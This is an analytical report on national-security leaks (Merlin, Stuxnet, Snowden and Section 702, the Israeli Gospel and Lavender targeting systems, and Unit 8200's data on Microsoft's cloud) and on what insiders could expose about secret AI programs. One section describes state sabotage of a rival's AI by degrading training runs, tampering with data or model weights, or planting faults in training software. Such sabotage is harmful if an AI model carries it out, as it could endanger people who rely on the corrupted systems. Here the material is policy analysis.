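The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, in its second *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling* decision (2017), threw out one count because prosecutors had not shown that Sterling passed Risen a document in Virginia, where they tried him. The court left his sentence unchanged. Sterling left prison in January 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USA v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling*.

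### General Cartwright and Stuxnet

The United States later sabotaged Iran's nuclear program more effectively with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz. It worked on the worm with Israel under an operation called Olympic Games. In June 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* described the operation in detail, including President Obama's decision to expand what President Bush had started.

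The FBI's investigation led to James Cartwright, a retired Marine general who had been the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military. In October 2016 he pleaded guilty to lying to investigators about his contacts with Sanger and another journalist. He denied being the original source and said he was trying to protect American interests by talking to reporters who already had the story. Prosecutors asked for two years in prison. Obama pardoned him on 17 January 2017, before sentencing, while Sterling was still in prison.

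Cartwright's rank probably helped him, but the two cases also differed in what a trial would have revealed. Officials reportedly feared that prosecuting someone for the Stuxnet leak would force the government to confirm a joint operation with Israel. Charging him with lying to the FBI avoided most of that problem. The fear was reasonable, because prosecutors in the Sterling trial had to publish CIA cables about Merlin. Publishing them created a problem that the leak had not. Two diplomats told Bloomberg that international inspectors would probably review the intelligence they had received about Iran, since the cables proved that the CIA had planted doctored nuclear designs there.

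If the United States and an ally sabotaged a rival's AI, the US government might be similarly reluctant to take a leaker to court. It could still cancel the person's clearance without a trial.

### What an insider could report about AI sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discussed this kind of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. Hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly, an attack that *Superintelligence Strategy* compares to Stuxnet. Insiders might tamper with the data or the model's weights. If these methods failed, states could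 attack power supplies or even bomb data centres.

Deterrence works only if rivals know about the threat, so a government might announce the policy and keep the operations secret. A leak that only confirmed the policy would then do little damage, but it would tell the public little.

As many people could be briefed on an AI sabotage operation as on Merlin, but few of them could judge whether it would work. Prosecutors emphasized in the indictment that Sterling lacked scientific training, and an operations officer who doubted an AI sabotage plan would face the same objection. A machine-learning engineer who built the sabotage code would understand how easily someone could repair it, but might never learn where the agency planned to use it.

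Legal approval would also limit what an insider could complain about. According to the indictment, the government had authorised Merlin at the appropriate levels, and Sterling objected that the plan was reckless. Suppose an agency lets a rival steal advanced training software with a hidden fault that ruins long runs. If the rival's engineers find the fault, they can remove it and keep software that may be better than their own. An employee who only thought this unwise could not report it as an urgent concern, but probably could if they knew that officials had told Congress a repair would take a year and that the agency's own testers had since done it in a week.

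Sabotage code could also escape its target, as Stuxnet did when it infected tens of thousands of computers. Less obviously, the sabotage might make the rival's model less reliable without making it noticeably weaker. If the rival then put that model in charge of weapons or a power grid, people outside the contest could die. An insider with test results showing this effect would have concrete evidence to report.

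### What a leak would put at risk

A leak that revealed the method would let the target find the fault, fix it and search its other systems for similar ones. The leak could also expose an agent inside the rival's laboratory to prison or execution. The United States might lose its ability to monitor the project too, because hackers who can corrupt a training run can usually also watch it. If the project were dangerous, losing that information could be worse than losing the ability to sabotage it.

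Whether a leak provokes retaliation is harder to assess, because a rival may be responding to the sabotage and not to the news of it. Iranian hackers began attacking the websites of American banks in late 2011, months before Sanger's article, and attacked much more heavily after it. Iran had known since 2010 that somebody had sabotaged Natanz, so it already had a grievance, though the article may have made it more certain whom to blame. A leak about an AI operation that the target had not noticed would be more dangerous, since it would reveal both the sabotage and who was responsible. It could also lead the rival to treat every later failure in its data centres as an attack.

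An insider can avoid much of this by leaving out the method, which Congress would rarely need. A newspaper might not need it either, but its editors would want proof, which might well contain the method.

### When the victim finds out first

A security company, not an insider, exposed Stuxnet's existence. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian firm, found the worm while investigating an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting. Researchers in several countries spent months analyzing the worm and worked out that it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Sanger's sources supplied information that could not be found in the code, including which governments were responsible and how the president had decided to continue after the worm escaped.

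Victims of AI sabotage may have less evidence than victims of Stuxnet did. Stuxnet broke machines and left copies of itself on computers that outsiders could examine. Corrupted training data might leave only a disappointing model, which AI developers also produce without sabotage. The evidence would also be inside a closely guarded data centre, where outsiders could not easily examine it.

Even a victim that finds the sabotage may say nothing. A company might not want its investors to know, and a government might prefer to feed the saboteurs false results. Iran has apparently never published the plans that Merlin left in Vienna. But a credible accusation by a victim would help insiders in the United States. The intelligence committees would know what to ask about, and an employee could answer their questions without being the first to reveal that the program existed.

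## Edward Snowden's disclosures and the reforms that followed

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor at the NSA, had copied from its networks. Snowden exposed dozens of programs, whereas Thomas Drake and Jeffrey Sterling had each objected to one, and his leak led to more new law than theirs did. An AI surveillance system would probably work on the data that some of these programs still collect, though the programs did not depend on modern AI.

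### What the documents showed

The first story, published in *The Guardian* on 5 June, reproduced a secret court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls, every day for about three months. The records included the phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The order relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Since 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some surveillance in advance, had accepted that bulk call records were relevant because analysts could not find the useful ones without having the rest.

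An analyst would start from a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism, then look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The privacy board later illustrated how quickly this grows. If each number has 75 new contacts, the first step brings in 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 420,000.

*USA Today* had described a database of this kind in 2006, but phone companies disputed the story and the government would not confirm it, so the matter remained unsettled until the order leaked.

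Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the general rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching their messages once a year. The NSA sends a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company has to hand over that account's messages. The NSA called this program PRISM, and its slides named nine providers, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Early news reports said the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers. The companies denied it, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later described a process based on individual identifiers, so the reports had probably misread the slides.

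When Americans write to a surveillance target, their messages end up in the database too. The agencies can search it for an American's name or email address without a warrant, and Congress has argued about those searches since Snowden's disclosures.

The NSA also uses Section 702 to collect messages from the cables that carry internet traffic, with help from telecommunications companies. Until 2017, this "upstream" collection included messages that merely mentioned a target's identifier. The surveillance court found in 2011 that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year this way, but the government released the ruling only after Snowden's leak. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, had exposed some of the cable-tapping in 2006 with documents about a locked room in San Francisco where AT&T copied traffic. Klein knew what the equipment did but could not see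 how the NSA used the data, and a technician at an AI data centre might have the same problem.

The NSA collects a great deal of data outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, with no court involved. In October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centres.

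Snowden could copy so many files because moving files was part of his job. He was a systems administrator at the NSA's site in Hawaii, so his large transfers set off no alerts, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). His workstation also had a security gap that the NSA apparently did not know about. When he took a new job with Booz Allen Hamilton in March 2013, his new workstation did not have this gap, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old building after hours to copy more. In May he told his employer that he needed medical leave and flew to Hong Kong.

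### What Snowden reported inside the NSA

Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had raised concerns about "clearly problematic programs" with more than ten officials. No public record confirms those conversations. PBS reported that in May 2014 the NSA released an email he had sent to its lawyers in April 2013 and said it could find no other communication from him raising concerns. He had first tried to contact a journalist about four months before he sent that email.

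Snowden's email asked whether a training course was right to rank executive orders alongside statutes. According to Lawfare, a lawyer replied that an executive order could not override a statute and invited Snowden to call, but he never did. The NSA said the email "posed a legal question" and did not allege wrongdoing, Good Morning America reported. In comments reproduced by Lawfare, Snowden answered that the email proved the NSA had been wrong to deny any such contact. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, told VICE News that Snowden suspected the NSA of releasing documents selectively and would not discuss them.

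The NSA's side of this exchange is more convincing. Snowden's question had some bearing on whether a president could authorise surveillance that Congress had not, but no reader would have recognised it as a complaint about a program. The House committee also found no co-worker or supervisor who remembered him questioning the legality or morality of surveillance, and one colleague recalled him saying that he had no qualms about it. However, the committee did not interview his colleagues. It spoke to officials from the agencies he had embarrassed, who had read reports of interviews conducted by others. Snowden may well have complained informally to people who later did not want to acknowledge it, but he almost certainly made no formal complaint.

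Snowden said that contractors who complained had no protection. He was largely right about the laws written for intelligence staff, which did not protect contractors from reprisals until 2018, as DeVine notes.

The House committee replied that other rules covered Snowden. A 1982 Pentagon regulation required senior leaders to make sure nobody suffered for reporting questionable intelligence activities, and an official in the intelligence community inspector general's office advised the committee that this applied to contractors. The committee also cited a law protecting defence contractors' staff, but conceded that it mainly covered lawbreaking related to a contract, which was not what Snowden objected to. To rely on the regulation, a contractor would have had to know about it and trust the Pentagon to enforce it. Drake's prosecution, which had collapsed only two years earlier, gave contractors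 reason to doubt that the Pentagon would.

Better whistleblower protection might not have changed much, because the surveillance court had repeatedly renewed the phone-records program and the intelligence committees knew about it. An inspector general would probably have told Snowden that the program was legal. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee and objected to the program, could not describe it in public. On 12 March 2013 he asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." He later apologised for the answer.

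Snowden called James Clapper's March 2013 testimony to Congress his breaking point. The House Intelligence Committee pointed out that he had begun mass downloading eight months earlier, in July 2012, two weeks after he was reprimanded for arguing with managers. The testimony therefore cannot explain why he started, though it may have affected what he did with the files.

An employee who objected to a secret AI surveillance program could be in the same position. If the court and the committees had approved the program, an official complaint would mostly go to people who already knew about it and had agreed to it.

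### How the phone-records program ended

The challenge to Section 702 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* failed in February 2013 because the plaintiffs could not prove that their communications had been or would be intercepted. The order that leaked four months later named a Verizon subsidiary whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the ACLU sued within a week.

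President Obama appointed a review group of five outside advisers in August 2013. They reported in December that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could have obtained what they needed with ordinary court orders. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. By three votes to two, it concluded that the program had no sound legal basis and should end.

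Officials had publicly credited NSA surveillance with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events. When outsiders examined the list, the NSA's phone records appeared to have mattered in at most one. That case concerned Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent several thousand dollars to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. The claim had lasted that long because only people with clearances could check it.

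Obama kept the program but reduced the searches from three steps to two and required the surveillance court to approve each starting number. On 7 May 2015, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised the program. The judges reasoned that records of everybody's calls could not all be "relevant" to an investigation in any ordinary sense of the word. The government argued that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing the law in 2010 and 2011. The judges disagreed, because the interpretation had been secret and many members of Congress had not known about it.

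Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, which forced Congress to act. The USA FREEDOM Act, signed on 2 June, banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could still use a court order to obtain the records of a suspect's contacts and of those people's contacts. The act also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and required the government to review the court's significant rulings for release.

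The replacement program worked badly. In 2018 it collected more than 434 million call records from only 11 targets. That year the NSA began deleting all the records it had collected under the program since 2015, because phone companies had sent records the agency was not entitled to have. It shut the program down in early 2019. The privacy board found that the program had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Section 215 itself expired in March 2020.

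Snowden's leak clearly caused the first of these changes. The court had been renewing the original program roughly every 90 days since 2006, and nothing suggests that it was about to stop. The second program ended mostly because it was expensive and unreliable, though the privacy board could say so publicly only because the program was no longer secret.

Moalin, the only defendant known to have been caught partly through the bulk program, had meanwhile appealed. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that the program was illegal and might well have been unconstitutional. It also found that officials' public statements about how much the records had helped were inconsistent with the classified file. But the judges upheld Moalin's conviction because they did not think the records had tainted the evidence used at his trial, and he stayed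 in prison.

### New rules for spying abroad

American law gives little protection to foreigners overseas, so the limits on spying on them came from the president. The disclosures infuriated foreign governments, particularly Germany's, after reports in October 2013 that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In January 2014, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which restricted the use of information collected in bulk to six purposes, including counterterrorism and cybersecurity. It also extended to foreigners some of the rules on how long agencies could keep Americans' information.

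The six purposes were broad enough to cover most of what the NSA was already doing, and nobody could sue to enforce them. European courts had more influence over the next set of rules. The European Union's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic needed a replacement, so in 2022 President Biden issued an executive order that superseded most of the directive and created a review body for complaints from Europeans, though a later president can revoke the order.

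Companies responded faster than governments. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others decided to encrypt the links between their data centres, according to a Century Foundation essay by Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received Snowden's documents. A new president cannot reverse that change by signing an order.

### Why Section 702 survived

The privacy board had condemned the phone-records program, but in July 2014 it found that the core of Section 702 was legal and had helped to stop terrorist plots, though it had doubts about upstream collection and searches for Americans. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and again in 2024, when an amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

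The program has grown a great deal since the leak, despite the publicity. The government reported about 89,000 targets in 2013 and, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), 349,823 in 2025. Publicity did make the program easier to measure, since nobody outside government could have made that comparison before 2013.

Some of the rules also failed in practice. The NSA's inspector general found that in early 2019 analysts had searched for Americans using terms the agency's lawyers had not approved. One analyst admitted to running unapproved searches every day for several weeks. More than five years after promising reforms, the NSA still had not finished a system for preventing such mistakes. The inspector general completed the report in September 2021, but the public saw it only after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, as POGO's *Declassified Report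 Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes. The number of improper searches is still redacted.

Individual analysts have also abused the database. One looked up two people the analyst had met through an online dating service, and two others checked a possible tenant for a property they owned. In its 2023 review, the privacy board called violations at the NSA relatively few, and most of those described in the 2021 report appear to have been careless. But in 2017, the surveillance court accused the agency of an "institutional 'lack of candor'" for failing to disclose forbidden searches of upstream data. That spring, the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

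The FBI's record was worse. It ran nearly five million searches for Americans between 2019 and 2022, POGO reports, and some used the names of a US senator, a state judge and Black Lives Matter protesters. Much of this became public when the government released court rulings, as the 2015 act encourages, so the first leak reduced the need for a second. The FBI then tightened its internal approval rules, and Congress wrote them into law in 2024. The FBI's searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the widespread violations had stopped. But the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used more search terms about Americans, up from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024.

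The privacy board's judgement that the phone program had stopped no attacks was probably the most influential official finding of the period. It depended on members who could read the files and did not work for the agencies. President Trump's removal of three members, all Democrats, weakened this kind of checking, because the board needs a quorum to issue reports like those of 2014 and 2023. A judge ruled two of the removals unlawful, but an appeals court blocked the members' return.

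### The lapse in June 2026

Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026. Republican rebels in the House defeated a five-year renewal and the 18-month one that President Trump wanted, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that increased the penalties for abuse and required the FBI to justify searches for Americans in writing, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). That bill did not become law, and the authority expired on 12 June after two short extensions.

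*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Trump made Section 702 harder to renew by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. Many Democrats who had supported Section 702 would not give its powers to Pulte.

Collection has continued regardless. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a court approval lasts for its full term even if the law behind it expires. The surveillance court had approved another year of Section 702 on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours a warrant requirement. The Center also notes that Yahoo lost a similar dispute in 2008, when it refused to comply after an earlier law lapsed. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need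 a separate court order for each target after March 2027.

In June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Under such an order, the courts could have less involvement in the surveillance than they had under Section 702.

In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives, when Democrats will control both chambers (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, supports the program and also wants to finish before then. He expects that any renewal next year would be "a very different 702". Wyden told Sledge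 that he had never felt so close to real reform. By 18 November the negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

### Evidence of harm

The House committee reported that Snowden caused "tremendous damage" and took more than 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence matters that had nothing to do with privacy. Members of both parties endorsed the report unanimously. The committee estimated that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to repair the damage and would eventually spend billions.

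The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents. By June 2016 it had identified 13 high-risk issues, according to highlights published by the House Intelligence Committee. Eight concerned military capabilities, and the committee warned that American troops would be in greater danger if Russia or China had the information. The published version redacts the capabilities. It also does not establish whether either country had the information, because the Pentagon was assessing everything Snowden might have exposed, not only what newspapers printed.

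The number of documents Snowden took is uncertain. Gellman pointed out that Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. The director of the NSA said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched or might have downloaded. The committee criticised the intelligence agencies for assessing only a small part of the collection.

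The committee also said that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Moscow, but its evidence is secret. It quoted a Russian legislator who said that Snowden "did share intelligence", though the legislator seems to have inferred this from how security services usually behave. Snowden denies giving Russia anything and says he took no documents there.

The report contains mistakes that make the rest harder to trust. It said that Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the official record, which showed that Snowden scored 3,550 when he needed 2,250. Gellman was hardly neutral, since the committee's condemnation covered his own articles, but anyone with access to the records could check the score.

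There is some public evidence that the disclosures carried risks. In January 2014 *The New York Times* posted a slide with faulty redactions that revealed an NSA employee's name and a surveillance target. Snowden also told a Hong Kong newspaper about NSA hacking of computers in Hong Kong and mainland China. That is ordinary espionage against a rival, and revealing it did nothing for Americans' privacy. Officials say some targets changed how they communicated and the agencies lost sources of intelligence that had saved lives. They have not published enough to show how often that happened, or how much of it would have happened anyway as encryption spread.

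Gellman raised the harder problem of deciding what counts as harm. When Google encrypted its internal links, the NSA lost a source of intelligence and had to approach the company through legal channels. An agency would record as damage what a privacy advocate would call the point of the leak. Eric Holder, whose Justice Department had charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had harmed American interests but had also performed a public service by starting the debate.

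The harm and the benefit of Snowden's disclosures came mostly from different documents. The Verizon order did more than any other document to change the law, and it revealed little that a careful terrorist would not already have assumed. Someone exposing an illegal AI surveillance program might likewise need to leak only a few pages, such as the legal opinion approving it. Copying the whole archive, or the model, would be much harder to justify.

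### What the leak cost Snowden

In June 2013 prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. Together the charges carry up to 30 years in prison, and prosecutors could add more. The State Department cancelled his passport, and he got no further than a Moscow airport, where he spent more than five weeks before Russia granted him asylum. The House committee said he "fled" to Russia, but Gellman says he was trying to reach Ecuador and that the American government stranded him.

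President Vladimir Putin made Snowden a Russian citizen in September 2022, seven months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In October 2026 Snowden's lawyer said that Snowden's wife and children were applying for citizenship through the standard procedure, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026). Snowden avoided prison, but he depends on a government that jails its own leakers and journalists. His critics often use this against him, although it has no bearing on whether the phone-records program was legal.

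Snowden has said he would return to face trial if a jury could hear why he acted, but American courts do not allow that defence.

The Justice Department also sued Snowden on the day his 2019 memoir, *Permanent Record*, came out, because he had not submitted it to the CIA and the NSA for the review his secrecy agreements required. It did not try to stop sales, but in 2020 it won a judgment for more than $5 million in royalties and speaking fees. The government did not have to show that the book contained secrets, so an AI engineer with the same kind of agreement could lose the proceeds of a memoir that revealed nothing classified.

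### Monitoring AI on Section 702 data

The main safeguards on Section 702 data apply when someone searches it. Since 2018 the law has defined a "query" as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications of or about Americans. The FBI counted 7,413 of these searches, and reformers want to require a warrant for them.

An AI model's search might not fit the definition of a query about an American. Suppose an analyst asks a model to read a foreign target's messages and list everyone who seems sympathetic to the target. The list includes 40 Americans, although the analyst never typed an American's name. Agency lawyers could argue that no query about an American took place. The official count of such queries would then stay the same, and a warrant rule based on search terms would not apply. The lawyers could also decide that each of the 40 was a query. Either decision would probably be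 recorded in a classified memo.

The Senate intelligence committee's proposal for advance reports on novel uses of AI would cover part of this. The reports should include the first use of AI on Section 702 messages, but not necessarily later uses or a better model doing a job the committees already knew about. Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, has requested an inspection power that would let his office check the logs instead of relying on an agency's description of them.

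Neither proposal would give the public any information directly. A simple addition would be to publish each year, alongside the existing count of searches, how many Americans' communications an AI system had singled out. The agencies might object that they cannot count this reliably, as they have said about the number of Americans whose messages they collect under Section 702. A bill already before Congress, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 without amending it, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the defence bill does the same, the 2018 definition will still apply to the next models the agencies use.

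## Secret AI systems that insiders have exposed in Israel and China

The disclosures from Israel and China concern automated systems that governments were already using to choose people to kill, watch or detain, whereas the programs that Drake, Sterling, Snowden and Hale disclosed involved little or no AI. These cases are useful evidence of how much insiders can explain about an AI system and whether disclosure changes anything. They are a poor guide to the legal risks an American would run, because the insiders lived under different laws.

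### The Gospel

In November 2023, less than two months after Hamas's attack of 7 October, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described the Gospel, an AI system that recommends buildings for Israel to bomb in Gaza. Israeli and Palestinian journalists run +972, which reported the story with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The report relied on seven unnamed current and former members of Israel's intelligence community.

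The army had publicly praised the Gospel in a statement on 2 November, so the system's existence was not a secret. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had already told an Israeli newspaper that the army's AI targeting machine produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas officers had once found about 50 a year.

The insiders also described how people used it. One said that officers worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Five said that the file on each private home listed how many civilians a strike would probably kill. Commanders could set a general limit. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could strike any target in the files if the strike would probably kill five civilians or fewer.

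The army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, roughly four times the daily rate of its 2014 war in Gaza. That pace fits the description of a much faster process, but it doesn't show how many of the targets came from the Gospel or how good they were. Some of the seven also drew on their experience of earlier wars.

### Lavender

The two outlets published a much more detailed account the following April. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. Unlike the Gospel, which marks buildings, Lavender marks people. According to the officers, it compares surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The army chose a threshold, and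 anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90% were connected to Hamas. The officers said the army then let them act on Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a targeted man entered his family's home. The air force would then bomb the house, usually at night.

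The Israeli military (IDF) disputed most of this. +972 had shared the officers' accounts with *The Guardian* (Fortune, 2024), and the IDF sent that newspaper a long reply. The table combines that reply with the IDF's statements to +972.

| Subject | The officers' account | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that scores people as possible militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence; the army uses no AI that predicts who is a terrorist |
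| People marked | As many as 37,000 | No such kill list exists |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders | Commanders assess each strike individually and reject any with excessive expected harm |

Much of the army's reply describes its rules, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers under pressure ignored the rules or followed them only as a formality. The army's claim that it has no AI for predicting who is a terrorist is harder to believe, because in 2023 the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants.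 He said the army had used it in 2021, and +972 obtained his slides. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the Israeli army opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

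### How much Lavender's error rate shows

If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time and marked 37,000 people, it wrongly marked about 3,700. This estimate is rough, and the true number could easily be higher. An officer +972 calls B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total changed with the threshold. When the army ran short of targets, it lowered the threshold, and Lavender then sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers. A check of several hundred names at one threshold would not reveal the error rate at a lower one.

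The definition of a militant was also loose. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted some of Lavender's mistakes as successes. The American drone records that Hale leaked had a similar weakness, because the military counted most of the unintended dead as enemies.

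Checking that a target was male would have caught few errors. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

None of these figures shows how many people the army bombed after Lavender marked them, or how many civilians died because of the software rather than the rules people set on acceptable deaths. An army could have allowed 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant without any AI, though finding the militants would have taken far longer.

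### What the officers could see, and when they spoke

Each person in a secret program sees only part of it, but reporters could partly overcome this problem with Lavender by combining six officers' accounts. One officer knew what had gone into the training data. B. knew how little time the human check took. Another had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, on his own initiative, because the pace of attacks had slowed. Piecing together a secret program with a small staff, such as one to sabotage a rival's AI, would be harder because reporters might find only one source.

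Not all the officers opposed what they described, which makes their accounts more believable. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer defended not spending time checking junior targets. B. agreed to an interview partly because he had come to think that killing so many Palestinians would make Israel less safe in the long run.

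The story came too late to affect the practice it described, because the army, according to the officers, had already stopped bombing junior militants' homes on a large scale. Some gave American pressure as part of the reason. One said the bombing lasted only a week or two and ended mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. The article still gave the public and lawyers a record of what had happened. Because +972 Magazine kept the officers anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether the army has punished any of them.

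### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

Another leak about Unit 8200's work had a much clearer effect because a company owned part of the system and could withdraw it. Microsoft was already under pressure over its sales to Israel. According to Fortune, the Associated Press had found that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then compare the results with its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft (2025) responded in May that an internal review and an outside inquiry, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

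On 6 August *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The report, which +972 Magazine published as *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents. The project began after the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. Before then the unit could store the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects, but it now aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

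The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. They did not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

A collection of recordings this large is of limited use without software to search, transcribe and sort it, though storing it does not require AI. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the collection to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the collection for an excuse. Several sources defended the project and said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

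Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to monitor civilians, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The army went further and denied that Microsoft was helping it store or process data, or had done so before.

Microsoft's own inquiry undermined that statement. On 15 August the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, 50 days after the story was published, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off the services involved.

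For anyone considering such a disclosure, the most important detail is that Microsoft's investigators knew what to look for in their second review because insiders had described it. The earlier review had found nothing. Microsoft's privacy rules stopped the investigators from opening the customer's files, so they worked from invoices, emails and other business records. As Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), *The Guardian* had sources outside the company with information that Microsoft could not reach.

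A secret AI program that runs on a commercial cloud could have the same weakness from the government's point of view, because it would depend on a supplier with its own rules, staff and reputation. But the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security requires American agencies to prevent a supplier from doing what Microsoft did.

Withdrawing the services probably did not end the surveillance. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI services, including translation, to the ministry.

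### What happened inside Microsoft

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and said its findings had not changed. It promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts. It has also created a channel for employees to report possible misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wish.

Microsoft also made a promise about employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that senior people at Microsoft worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists, and the inquiry looked at whether some staff felt torn between the company and the army. An American AI company whose engineers hold clearances could have a similar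 problem even if every engineer is loyal to it, because secrecy law may forbid them to tell their managers what a customer is doing.

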